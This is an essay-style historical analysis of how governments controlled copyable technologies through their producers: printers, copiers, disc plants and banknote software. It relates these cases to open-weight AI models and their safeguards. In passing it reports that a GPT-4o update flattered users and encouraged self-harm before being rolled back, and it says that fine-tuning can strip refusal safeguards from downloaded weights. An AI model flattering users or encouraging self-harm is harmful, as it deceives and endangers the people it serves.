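# Controlling a copyable technology after its production spreads: the historical record and frontier AI

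## How content is controlled through its producers

Producer control means governing what content exists or circulates by licensing, limiting or instructing those who can produce it. Governments have used it on printers, disc factories and companies that write encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The targets are usually copyable technologies, whose useful part costs far less to duplicate than to make the first time. Books and films on disc are examples, and so is a trained AI model, which is a very large file of numbers.

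Authorities go after producers mainly because there are fewer of them. In the late 1990s there was a push in the United States for a law requiring every encryption product to contain a back door that officials could open. In *Code 2.0*, the legal scholar Lessig (2006) lists some advantages of that plan for the government: it did not restrict individual use, and it regulated only manufacturers, who were far fewer than buyers and users.

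An authority sets a rule about content, then licenses a few producers or instructs the existing ones. Those producers apply the rule to their own output, and often to their customers, because they could lose their licence, monopoly or market if they disobey. Everyone else lacks the means to produce the content, so they need little monitoring.

This kind of control depends mainly on producers' fear of losing a privilege. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a communications theorist, wrote in 1983 that "most monopolies exist by grace of the police and the courts", which *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30* (2013) reprints. A printer who earns well because the state keeps rivals out has good reason to stay in its favor, while someone printing in secret has no such income to lose. Lessig similarly argues that the volunteers who built the early internet had ideological reasons to resist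 government, whereas a business with a lot of money at stake has little desire to do so.

Fear can also produce more enforcement than the authority asked for. Wu, in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, warns that making intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's speech, liable for that speech can lead them to suppress a good deal that is lawful. Mulligan (2013), in *Technological Intermediaries and Freedom of the Press*, adds that threats of liability let a government restrain, through the intermediary, speech it cannot restrain directly. A printer of other people's books is in much the same position.

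Either law or price alone may keep everyone else from producing. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, treats expense as a form of control over speech, alongside government rules and private intermediaries. When the price falls, production decentralizes, meaning that the ability to produce spreads from a few known parties to many, some of them unknown or out of legal reach. The authority can then lose control even if its licensees still obey its rule, because others produce the forbidden material.

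### Three different costs

"The cost of making a book" can mean the cost of making the first version, making one more copy, or acquiring the means of production. These costs can differ enormously, and one can fall without the others.

| | First version | One more copy | Means of production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed book | Writing, editing, setting the type | Paper, ink and a little press time | A press, type and trained workers |
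| Film on DVD | Shooting and editing the film, making the master disc | A pressed plastic disc | A studio for the film, a factory for the discs |
| AI model | Research, experiments and training | A file transfer | Data centers, owned or rented |

A printing press made both the first copy of a book and the cheap copies that followed. A reader who wanted another copy had to go to a printer or write it out by hand, so an authority could monitor copying by watching the presses. The press was a chokepoint, a step or input that few parties supply and everyone else needs. Factories were a similar chokepoint for DVDs until programmers broke the encryption on the discs and home computers got disc burners. A household could then copy a film for little more than the price of a blank disc, though making the film cost as much as ever.

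Copying an AI model does not require even a disc burner. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presents the model as the first open one to reach 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The download is about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. It fits on one ordinary hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

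Developing a leading model involves large costs that anyone who copies the finished file avoids. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research.

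The means of production cost even more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front. But a producer can rent computing instead. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, rented machines from cloud companies and spent $141 million on research computing over the year that Denain and Wu examined. Training models is therefore expensive, but a company willing to trail the leaders can do it for far less than the leaders spend.

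### Training, running and altering a model

Developers create a model by training it. Their computers feed it an enormous amount of text and other data, measure how badly it predicts that data, and repeatedly adjust its parameters so that it predicts slightly better. The resulting parameter values are the model weights. They encode what the model has learned, and anyone who holds them can run and alter the model.

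Training a model takes much more hardware than storing it. At sixteen bits per number, K3's weights take up about 5.56 terabytes, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news desk. During training, the machines must also hold a correction for each weight, a running record of earlier corrections, and many intermediate results, bringing the total to tens of terabytes. About 70 high-end chips could hold the weights alone, but training the model takes a thousand or more. Moonshot has not published how many it used, or for how long.

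Running a model means using the finished weights to answer requests. The weights no longer change, so there is no need to store the corrections or their history. Moonshot also publishes K3's weights in a format that uses about four bits per number, which makes the download much smaller than 5.56 terabytes. K3 is still too large for a desktop computer, because all 896 of its specialised sub-networks have to be held in fast memory, even though it uses only 16 of them for each word or piece of a word. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do this work. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) estimates that this hardware would cost over 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, well beyond what a household supply can deliver.

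People and companies without much money can still use open models. 爱范儿 calculated that it would take about 25 well-equipped Mac minis just to hold K3, but a single one can run the smaller versions of R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone who wants to use K3 itself can pay a cloud company that has downloaded it.

Running costs have also come down steeply. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites Stanford's AI Index for a drop of more than 280-fold, between November 2022 and October 2024, in the cost of running a system as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Meanwhile the most expensive training run on record went from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions, in the estimates that Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts. (The comparison is a bit lopsided, since the running costs are for a fixed level of ability and the training costs follow the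 frontier as it moves.)

Altering a model means changing its weights after training. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of new data. It can make a model write in a company's house style or stop refusing certain requests. Gomes notes that the alterations most worrying for safety take negligible computing power, although a model the size of K3 still requires machines able to load it.

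Someone who has downloaded K3's weights can run the model, adjust it and pass it on, but may still be far from able to produce its successor. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that rebuilding a model with a different mix of data or a different architecture requires materials and training recipes that the developer may never have released.

Who can do all this depends on who has the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and other people use the model through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the developer can reproduce the model from scratch.

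The company that hosts a closed model can monitor its use, cut off abusers, update its protections or withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that once somebody downloads a model's weights, the developer loses these controls over that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hosted safeguards work only while the developer or a partner runs the model, so downloading the weights removes them. Trained-in safeguards, such as a learned tendency to refuse, remain in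 the downloaded weights, but fine-tuning can alter them.

Ordinary software faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when the French government asked Netscape to change the encryption in its early web browser so that officials could read users' traffic. But Netscape had opened its source code, so users could swap a spy-enabled version for another one (Lessig 1999). *The Limits in Open Code* concludes that a government can regulate closed code through the company that controls it, but loses much of that power when users can change the code themselves. Model weights are huge tables of numbers and harder to inspect than source code, but people can fine-tune them without reading them. Lessig thought governments could regain much of their power, even over open code, through small changes elsewhere in the network, such as the widespread use of digital identity certificates.

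### What it means for a control to survive

People who disagree about whether a control "still works" are often asking different questions. Three tests keep the questions apart:

- The legal test: the rule stays in force. Nobody has repealed it or let it lapse, and the authority still tries to apply it.
- The ordinary-user test: the rule still limits what most people do, including people who would happily ignore it if that took no effort.
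- The determined-actor test: the rule still stops people who will spend money, learn skills or break the law to get around it.

US export rules on encryption limited ordinary users' access to it but did not stop determined people from getting it. In Lessig's account, technically skilled people could find encryption in many places online, whatever the rules said. But Netscape and IBM would not sell software that broke US law, so the rules held back the development of commercial products with encryption built in. Opponents had correctly predicted that a law could not stop code from crossing borders, but the rules still had a large effect. Lessig argues more generally that internet controls can be useful even when some people can get around them.

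How much a lock helps depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A film studio can tolerate a few skilled copiers as long as most of the audience still pays. If the worry is that one person might use a technology to kill many people, a control that stops only casual users leaves the main danger in place, though it may reduce the number of people who try.

A few developers now apply safeguards to the most capable AI models, while others publish weights that anyone can download, run and alter. As the downloadable models improve, how long can those safeguards last by each of the three tests, and where could control move next?

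## Licensing the printing press in England and France

From 1557 to 1695, with interruptions, English governments controlled printing through a small group of London tradesmen, the members of the Stationers' Company. The Company was a guild of booksellers, bookbinders and printers dating from 1403. Queen Mary gave it a royal charter in 1557, and from then on only its members and people with a separate grant from the Crown could print anything for sale in England.

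In the charter's preamble, Mary complained of seditious and heretical books and promised a remedy. Many historians have concluded that the Crown gave the stationers a monopoly in return for their agreement to police the press. In *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, the legal historian Deazley (2008) gives some reasons to doubt that the exchange was so deliberate. The guild had been asking for a charter since 1542. Elizabeth, a Protestant, confirmed the charter in 1559 in almost the same words, including the commitment to Catholic doctrine, which would be odd if she saw it mainly as a tool of religious censorship. On this view, the stationers wanted the privileges that other guilds had, and the talk of heresy helped them get the charter.

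### Two kinds of licence

To print a book, a member needed a licence from the Company's wardens and had to enter the title in the Company's register. The entry gave him a permanent, exclusive right to print it. In December 1557 the Company fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing without a licence. These rules governed who owned a title. In 1559 Elizabeth gave a commission of churchmen the separate job of approving books' contents before publication.

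For decades, few stationers sought official licences, though they were diligent about getting their company's licence, which protected their income. The bibliographer W. W. Greg, whose count Deazley cites, found only about fifty official licences among the 1,600 entries in the stationers' register between 1557 and 1571. The share rose to 42 percent in the 1580s. Stationers seem to have assumed that only religious, political and foreign books needed official approval. When the government wanted to suppress a particular book, it mostly relied on proclamations and treason law.

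### The caps on printers and presses

By 1577 no more than ten stationers controlled the most profitable books, including Bibles, law books, almanacs and the standard Latin grammar. Other printers attacked these monopolies, as Deazley recounts in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008). Their unofficial leader, John Wolfe, maintained that any man could print any lawful book regardless of the Queen's commands, and he went to prison for it in 1582. After he acknowledged his error the following year, the Stationers' Company admitted him and gave him a share in one of the monopolies he had attacked, the right to print the ABC and the Catechism.

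In May 1586 the holders of these monopolies petitioned the Privy Council, the Queen's inner circle of advisers. They argued that if every man could print, heresy and treason would spread, "whereas if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". They had an obvious commercial motive, but their petition is one of the clearest statements of the case for producer control.

Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a royal court of privy councillors and judges, issued a decree that gave the stationers most of what they wanted. It required anyone with a press to register it with the Company and banned presses outside London, except at Oxford and Cambridge. London then had 53 presses. Nobody could use a press less than six months old until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London judged that the number of printers had fallen far enough. The two bishops also had to approve books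 before printing. The Company's wardens could search for illegal printing, seize the press and type, and have them melted, sawn up or battered at a smith's forge. Breaking the Company's internal rules also became an offence before the Star Chamber, so the state was enforcing the stationers' private property rights.

The court issued a much more detailed decree in 1637, which Rushworth reprints in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*. The decree named twenty master printers and allowed no others except the King's and the universities' printers. Each could keep two presses, or three if he had been Master or Upper Warden of the Company. This limited London to somewhere above forty presses, well below the number in 1586. Each printer also had to post a £300 bond, backed by sureties, and would forfeit it if he printed an unlicensed book.

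Licensing became more thorough too. Senior judges approved law books, the secretaries of state approved books on history and politics, and the bishops or the universities approved nearly everything else. An author or printer had to submit two copies of the manuscript, and the licenser kept one so that nobody could change the text afterwards. Printers needed a new licence to reissue an old book.

The decree also covered the printers' suppliers. A carpenter who made a press, a smith who forged its ironwork or a landlord who let a room to a printer had to tell the Company first. The decree allowed only four founders to cast type. Almost any competent joiner could build a wooden press, but cutting and casting good type took rarer skills, so the founders were probably the better chokepoint. Anyone who set up an unauthorised press faced the pillory and a whipping through the streets of London.

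The court blamed much of the secret printing on unemployed journeymen (trained printers without their own shops), and it ordered master printers to hire them even if they did not need the extra workers. The cap on legal presses had helped leave these journeymen without work.

### Collapse and restoration

In July 1641 Parliament, by then in open conflict with Charles I, abolished the Star Chamber and the High Commission, the church court that helped to enforce the decree. The decree rested on the authority of those courts, so it lapsed with them. The London bookseller George Thomason had started collecting whatever the presses produced. By 1661 he had about 22,000 pamphlets, newsbooks and other items, roughly 2,000 of them from 1642 alone.

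Parliament soon disliked the freedom it had created. It brought back licensing in 1643 and passed further controls in 1647 and 1649, but did not restore the limit of twenty printers. The number of producers had meanwhile risen a lot, though the available counts measure slightly different things and are only roughly comparable.

| Date | Legal limit | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1586 | No new presses until the bishops agreed | 53 presses in London |
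| 1637 | 20 master printers, with two or three presses each | 20 named in the decree |
| 1649–50 | No fixed number | 67 printers in England who gave bonds not to print sedition |
| About 1660 | No fixed number | More than 60 printing houses in and around London |
| 1668 | 20 master printers | 35 master printers |

The 1649–50 figure comes from a history of the trade on British History Online, which describes the earlier attempts to limit printing as mostly ineffectual. The 1660 figure comes from *The London Printers Lamentation, or, the Press oppressed, and overprest*, a pamphlet from just after Charles II returned to the throne. Its anonymous writers wanted the King to cut the number of printers, so they had some reason to exaggerate. But Child, a historian of the trade, also gives sixty or seventy master printers for 1660.

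The pamphlet gives a plausible reason why more printers meant more sedition. There was not enough lawful work for sixty shops, so booksellers could tell a poor printer that he would get no ordinary jobs unless he also took the treasonable ones, which sold best. Roger L'Estrange, who became the King's Surveyor of the Press in 1663, had much the same theory. He wrote that printers without honest work "are forced to play the knaves in corners, or want bread".

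Charles II wanted to restore the old system. While the Commons were considering a printing bill in 1662, his secretary of state told them that, apart from the bill to settle the armed forces, nothing would do more for the peace of the kingdom. The printing bill became law nine days later. In the preamble to *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing* (British History Online), Parliament declared no means of prevention surer than "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses".

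This law, usually called the Licensing Act, copied most of the 1637 decree, including the twenty printers, the four founders, the £300 bonds and the division of books among licensers. Parliament let the surplus shops stay open but barred new master printers until deaths and other departures had brought the number down to twenty. Plague and the Great Fire of London sped up the decline, but 35 remained in 1668. The punishments were milder than before: a three-year ban from the trade for a first offence and a permanent one for a second, plus whatever fine, imprisonment or corporal punishment short of "Life or Limb" the judges thought fit. The printer John Streater got a clause exempting him by name from the whole Act.

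### How well it worked

The King's messengers, and not only the Company's wardens, could now carry out searches. L'Estrange would have liked to remove the Company from press regulation altogether, because he thought the printers and booksellers who were supposed to enforce the rules were undermining them. He had some grounds for this. According to Barnard, in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain*, Company officials sometimes impounded illegal books and then sold them on their own account. Other tradesmen split the printing of a dangerous pamphlet among several shops, left their names off it and distributed it before anyone could trace it.

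Barnard judges that censorship from 1557 to 1695 was inconsistent and usually ineffective. The authorities harassed the Quakers, a dissenting sect, for years, yet *The First Century of Quaker Printers* cites an estimate of more than 6,000 publications on their behalf in the second half of the seventeenth century, many of them small pamphlets. Some came out in years without licensing, but the total is still hard to reconcile with effective control.

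It is harder to tell what people never wrote or printed because of the rules. The historian Cyndia Clegg found that fewer than one percent of the books printed in England between 1603 and 1625 led the authorities to try to suppress them or punish someone. That could mean the censors were lax, or that most authors and printers avoided anything likely to get them into trouble. Barnard allows for some self-censorship but thinks people could express political and religious beliefs fairly freely.

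The system did confine commercial printing to London and the two university towns until 1695, apart from a press at York that the Act permitted. A secret press was easiest to run in a city with many legal ones, where type, paper, skilled workers and customers were nearby.

### Why Parliament let the Act lapse

The Licensing Act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. It first lapsed in 1679, during a fight over whether Charles II's Catholic brother James should inherit the throne. Charles tried to fill the gap the following year with a proclamation against unlicensed newsbooks. Parliament revived the Act in 1685, after James became king.

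The Act lapsed for the last time ten years later, as Deazley describes in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008). In January 1695 a Commons committee recommended renewing it along with other expiring laws, but the House refused to renew the Act, without a formal vote. The Lords restored it to the list of laws to be renewed, and the Commons sent Edward Clarke, the member for Taunton, to explain their objections. The Lords gave way on 18 April, and the Act expired in May.

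The Commons' first objection was that the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made". They added that the ordinary courts could punish treasonable and seditious writers anyway. Most of their other objections were commercial. The Act restrained trade, the Stationers' Company abused its position under it, and the Company had a monopoly on the Greek and Latin classics. The Commons made little case for a free press, though they did warn that a new licenser might mean "great Oppression".

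A lot of this came from the philosopher John Locke, a close friend of Clarke's. Locke had written to him about the Act in 1693, asking him to take some care of book buyers as well as booksellers. In a longer commentary the following year, he defended the liberty to print but directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", who charged too much for badly printed editions. He found it absurd that anybody should own the works of authors who had died before the invention of printing. He thought a publisher's rights in a living author's book might reasonably end 50 or 70 years after its publication or the author's death.

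The Act failed partly because there were too many presses. The limit of twenty printers had been unrealistic since the 1640s, and the Commons could point to decades of unlicensed books. Books from the Continent added to the problem. Paper was cheaper there, so Dutch printers could undercut English ones even on English Bibles, and Barnard thinks nobody could have policed that trade effectively.

But there had been even more printers in 1660, and Parliament had responded then by imposing strict limits, so the excess of printers can't explain why a later Parliament did the opposite. Politics had changed. In 1662 the King was pressing for licensing, and many members blamed the press for the civil war. By 1695 a revolution had replaced James II with William III, and Parliament was less inclined to trust anyone with a licenser's power. In 1693 it had the official licenser, Edmund Bohun, dismissed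 for approving a pamphlet which argued that William and Mary ruled by right of conquest. The Act had also worked poorly, so there was little to lose by dropping it, and the Company's monopoly had given the Act determined enemies.

The timing of the spread of presses also fits this account better. The number of London printers jumped after Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, and printers moved to Bristol, Norwich and smaller towns after the Act had expired, so in both cases the legal change came first. The low cost of a press mattered more afterwards, because it let new printers set up quickly once the legal barrier was gone. In the decade after the Act expired, ministers and bishops supported several bills to bring licensing back, but none passed.

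### Punishing and taxing what people had already published

The Licensing Act had both censored content and protected the stationers' property. After 1695, separate laws served these purposes, and none required permission before printing.

The main law on content was seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brought the government into contempt. Prosecutors could charge the author, printer or seller after a work was published. Judges generally decided whether the words were seditious, and left the jury to decide little more than whether the defendant had published them. The writer Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory in 1703 for a satire on the treatment of religious dissenters. In *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* (1704), he argued that a general stop to printing would be "a Prohibition of Knowledge". He also dismissed a proposal to tax printed news, which he expected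 to raise very little money.

Parliament introduced such a tax anyway in 1712. Publishers owed a halfpenny per copy for a newspaper on half a sheet of paper and a penny for one on a full sheet. This made cheap political papers less profitable without a censor having to read them. Publishers soon noticed that a paper of one and a half sheets counted as a pamphlet, for which they owed only a small charge per edition. Parliament did not close this loophole until 1725.

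The stationers had meanwhile been lobbying to get their property rights back, and the copyright statute of 1710, known as the Statute of Anne, restored a version of them. As *Copyright and the Public Interest* notes, the statute's full title begins "An act for the encouragement of learning", and it gave rights to authors as well as to those who bought their manuscripts. It protected new books for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive. Books already in print got 21 years. The Company still kept the register, but anyone could own a copyright, and registering one did not require a censor's approval.

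These measures still put pressure on printers, who could go to prison or lose money over what they printed, but the government no longer tried to decide in advance who could own a press. Instead, it had to find out about an objectionable work after it was in circulation, identify someone responsible and persuade a court. This took a lot of work for each pamphlet, but it didn't depend on keeping the number of printers small.

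### A modern reading of the English case

In *Understanding technology regulation through history* (2025), Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University, follows English law on the press from the 1470s to 1710 and finds a recurring pattern. Rulers welcomed the new technology at first and restricted it once it threatened them. In Cinar's account, regulation grew out of dealings among interest groups, and economic power was the deciding factor. When those groups formed an alliance, as the Crown and the Stationers' Company did, it took an outside disruption to correct the results.

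Cinar concludes that only groups with both money and a direct stake in the technology could influence its regulation, and that a wider range of groups had to be involved to avoid monopoly and censorship. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), he argues that large technology companies influence the rules on AI much as the rich printers influenced the rules on the press. He also thinks that AI is turning data into a commodity, as printing did with knowledge.

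The account of the alliance fits the evidence well. The stationers petitioned for the decree of 1586 and promoted that of 1637, and it took a civil war to break up the arrangement the first time. The claim about who has influence is less convincing for 1695. Locke was neither a printer nor a bookseller. He was an annoyed book buyer with a friend in Parliament, and his complaints turned up in the Commons' official reasons. (Rival printers and booksellers also stood to gain from the lapse, so the claim isn't hopeless.)

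Cinar acknowledges that AI operates at a scale and speed without historical parallel, and he offers the English case as a way to notice patterns rather than as a set of instructions. Because he does not address how consistently early modern governments enforced their laws, his comparison is more useful for asking who will write the rules on AI than for estimating how long those rules can remain effective.

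### French books from foreign presses

England had an advantage over France because hardly anyone outside Britain read English in this period. As Barnard points out, this gave the London trade something close to a closed market. Foreign printers produced English books for smuggling, but they had few other customers for them. French was the language of educated people across much of Europe, so a printer in Amsterdam or Geneva could make a good living from French books without selling any in France, and could sell them there too if he could get them across the border.

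The formal rules in France resembled those in England. The Crown limited Paris to 36 printing shops in 1686, a guild inspected the trade, and royal censors read manuscripts before publication. An author or publisher whose manuscript passed received a privilege, which was both an official approval and an exclusive right to sell the book. Because a privilege implied that the King endorsed the contents, censors hesitated to pass anything controversial, even if they saw no great harm in it, and such manuscripts often went abroad to be printed.

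One firm that profited was the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, founded in 1769. Neuchâtel is now in Switzerland but then belonged to the King of Prussia, so French police had no authority over its presses. The firm printed cheap pirated editions of ordinary French books. It also dealt in forbidden books. The trade used the euphemism "philosophical books" for these, which included attacks on religion, political slander and pornography.

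The historian Robert Darnton reconstructed much of this business from the firm's surviving letters. Booksellers in French towns sent their orders by post. To get the books over the mountains, the firm could hire smugglers who called themselves insurers. They charged a percentage of a shipment's value and promised to reimburse the owner if customs officers seized it. A publisher could therefore estimate the cost of French enforcement and add it to the price.

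French officials knew that strict censorship was sending work to foreign printers. Malesherbes, who directed the book trade from 1750 to 1763, thought that someone who read only officially approved books would be almost a century behind his contemporaries. He made heavy use of an existing device, the tacit permission, under which a censor read the manuscript as usual but the book came out without a privilege or any public sign of approval. The title page often gave a foreign city as the place of publication, and the officials who recorded these permissions pretended they were only admitting foreign books. This let French printers keep the work and gave the government some say over the text without the King having to endorse it.

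The most famous case is the *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot edited. The Crown revoked its privilege in 1759, after seven volumes had appeared. The last ten volumes of text came out together in 1765 under the name of a Neuchâtel publisher, but they were printed in Paris, where the authorities quietly tolerated the work.

Foreign firms stayed in business despite tacit permissions, because no censor could pass the most offensive books and pirated editions were cheap. A border measure hurt them more. In June 1783 the foreign minister, Vergennes, ordered that all imported books go to the Paris guild for inspection, wherever the buyer was. A crate from Geneva to Lyon, less than a hundred miles away, now had to travel by way of Paris. The order badly damaged the Neuchâtel firm's trade with France. It also hurt the legal imports of provincial booksellers, who protested loudly.

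## Registering, licensing and limiting copying machines

A cap on the number of master printers does not control copying machines that fit on a desk. As these machines reached offices and homes, some authorities regulated the machines themselves. Some rules limited who could own one or what it would copy. Others made its output traceable, so that the police could work back from a leaflet or a pirated disc to whoever made it. Traceable output would have helped English prosecutors after 1695, who had to track down the printers of anonymous pamphlets.

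### Typewriters and photocopiers in the Soviet bloc

A Romanian decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required citizens to register their typewriters with the police. Its stated aim, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, was to stop people typing anti-Communist leaflets. Radio Free Europe, a US-funded broadcaster, had covered the restrictions ten days earlier in its *Situation Report* (1983).

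Owners had to give the police a sample of their machine's type when they registered it, every year afterward, and after repairs. The letters on a mechanical typewriter wear and shift slightly with use, so an examiner could compare a leaflet with the samples on file. The police could refuse a permit to anyone they considered a threat to public order. Owners could not lend their machines, and private citizens could not own duplicators. The decree stayed in force until the revolution of December 1989. The number of people it deterred is hard to estimate because those who decided not to type leaflets left no record.

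Soviet rules were strictest for photocopiers. Institutes and offices kept them in locked rooms, and staff needed permission to copy anything. Vladimir Fridkin, a physicist, built one of the first Soviet photocopiers in 1953. Security officials had it destroyed a few years later because they feared his colleagues would use it to copy forbidden papers. The rules eased only in the last years of the Soviet Union. Photocopiers were fairly easy to guard because they were large and expensive and belonged to state institutions, whose managers had careers to protect. Typewriters were harder to guard because people kept them at home.

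The typewriter therefore became the main tool of samizdat, the uncensored writing that Soviet citizens themselves copied and passed around. The scholar Ann Komaromi explains in an interview with Alfaro that thin onionskin paper, when available, let a typist make several carbon copies at once and was easy to hide.

Gateway to Russia's *Samizdat* gives up to five copies per typing, and The Moscow Times (2011) gives five to ten. Some readers retyped a text before passing it on. If a typist made five copies and somebody retyped each of them once, also in fives, there would be 30 copies. Retyping the 25 new copies in the same way would bring the total to 155. The Moscow Times article puts a book's possible readership at hundreds, perhaps thousands.

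In December 1970 the KGB told the party leadership that more than 400 samizdat works on politics, economics and philosophy had appeared since 1965. Komaromi's database covers 300 samizdat journals. Parisi (2015) describes samizdat's authors and readers as perhaps not very numerous, but certainly active.

Photocopied samizdat was circulating by the 1970s, despite the locks. A first-hand account from Samara, published in openDemocracy, describes photocopied volumes of 500 or 600 pages that acquaintances lent out for a day or two at a time. One of the writer's friends waited a month for a James Hadley Chase thriller.

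The controls on machines thus failed to stop determined people, but they kept copies scarce for everyone else. An official edition of a popular novel could run to hundreds of thousands of copies, while samizdat readers had to wait their turn for one. The KGB had more success pursuing people than controlling typewriters. Arrests in 1972 and 1973 helped silence the *Chronicle of Current Events*, the best-known samizdat bulletin, for about a year and a half.

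### Licensing disc factories

A disc factory is much easier to find than a typewriter, and its owner has expensive equipment to lose. From the mid-1990s, several Asian governments began licensing these factories. *Fighting Piracy at the Source* attributes Malaysia's law largely to pressure from trading partners whose film, music and software companies were losing sales to pirated discs. The law regulated factories but not individual buyers.

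China issued a circular on disc manufacturing in 1994, Hong Kong passed an ordinance in 1998, and Malaysia passed its Optical Discs Act in 2000. The Hong Kong ordinance, published online by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, requires manufacturers to hold a licence and to make discs only on licensed premises. Malaysia's Ministry of Domestic Trade and Cost of Living also licenses factories that make master copies or blank recordable discs. A document that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained from US trade officials lists surprise inspections and time-limited licences among the conditions such laws impose.

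Licensed factories also had to put source identification codes on their discs. One code identifies the equipment that made the master, and another identifies the mould that shaped the plastic. Both appear near the center hole of every disc, where an investigator can use them to identify the plant. More than 80 percent of the world's CD plants adopted the codes, according to CDRinfo, a news site on disc technology. Many did so voluntarily, partly because record and film companies preferred plants that used them. The music industry wanted the European Union to make the codes compulsory, but CDRinfo reported that the European Commission declined. A Commission spokesman said that record companies could themselves insist on the codes.

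Hong Kong's customs service enforced the ordinance. In *Tighter optical disc production controls set* (2004), it announced a plan to make factories submit production records and documents showing that they had permission to copy the works.

The factories had a lot of spare room for piracy. IIPA (2018), an alliance of American copyright industries, counted as many as 1,077 plants across 80 countries and territories in 2006. They could press 31.8 billion discs a year, nearly five for every person alive. (The alliance cautions that a large number of plants in a country doesn't by itself prove piracy.)

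CDRinfo's *Officials Seize 1.64 Million Illegal DVDs In China* (2007) reports that in March 2007 Chinese officials raided a factory and warehouse in Guangzhou and seized 1.79 million discs, their largest haul of the year so far. They also found 30 machines for erasing the source codes, so someone evidently considered the codes enough of a risk to spend money on removing them. But the IIPA survey counted almost 9,000 production lines, which could each press about 3.6 million discs a year on average, so the whole haul amounted to about six months' output from one line.

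Licensing seems to have made factory piracy harder. IIPA wrote that factory regulation had become more effective, and that "burning", or copying onto blank discs with an ordinary computer drive, had become nearly its members' biggest problem in physical piracy. A shop with a few disc burners could supply a neighborhood without a factory. Licensing the makers of blank discs helped little, because the discs left the plant empty and most buyers had lawful uses for them. Faster internet connections then let people download films and music without a disc.

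The licensing laws outlasted most of the piracy they were meant to stop. In September 2025, Hong Kong Customs' *Register on the Licensees* (2025) still listed a plant in the Tai Po industrial estate, with its codes and the types of disc it could make. This control has remained in law for more than 25 years, though pirates now have little need for the machines it covers.

### Banknotes in copiers, printers and software

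Color copiers gave central banks a similar worry, because an office worker could now attempt counterfeiting that had once taken a skilled engraver. In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group on copiers and scanners, according to Currency News. In May 2000 the G10 central bank governors authorized work on a system to deter counterfeiting by personal computer, and the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) announced the result.

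The central bank puts a hidden digital watermark in the artwork of its notes. Participating manufacturers build equipment or software that checks images for the mark. If a user tries to reproduce a protected note, the process stops and a message appears.

The central banks got this adopted by asking the industry to help. A Federal Reserve statement in GCN (2004), a trade publication on government technology, said they were seeking the support of the digital imaging industry. Adobe added detection to its image editor Photoshop, and the banks asked it not to publicise the change. After this became public, Adobe said it would explain the feature on its website, and that other image programs and many digital color copiers already had the technology.

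The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which is behind the system, now has 36 members, according to its *About CBCDG* page, and its contract for the watermark runs to the end of 2029. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page says the system does not track users. This has probably helped the system last, as has the fact that most people never encounter it because they never try to copy a banknote.

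Tracking dots are more intrusive. Many color laser printers and copiers add a faint pattern of yellow dots to each page, which can encode the machine's serial number and the time of printing. Manufacturers introduced the dots to help governments trace counterfeiters, and told customers very little about them. In 2005 the EFF deciphered the pattern used by one line of Xerox printers. The dots appear on every color page, whatever is on it, so they can help identify a whistleblower as well as a forger. They also remove the need to collect samples from each machine, as the Romanian police did with typewriters.

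Neither measure ended digital counterfeiting. According to the US Secret Service, digital printing accounted for less than 1 percent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 1995 and nearly 60 percent of the $88.7 million recovered in 2013. The rise shows that many people could still print counterfeit money, but it doesn't show that detection was useless, because home printers had become much better and cheaper over that period.

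Counterfeit notes remain rare compared with genuine ones. The European Central Bank counted about 554,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes in circulation. Detection software may have contributed less to this low rate than raised ink, holograms and special paper.

Those features help explain why a fairly modest control has lasted for more than twenty years. A forged note still has to pass by hand, and a cashier can feel the paper or hold it up to the light. The software mainly has to deter people who would otherwise try copying a note on the office copier. The central banks also had to persuade only the few manufacturers that make most copiers, printers and image programs, and those companies gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Because the central banks design the notes, they can put the mark in every original.

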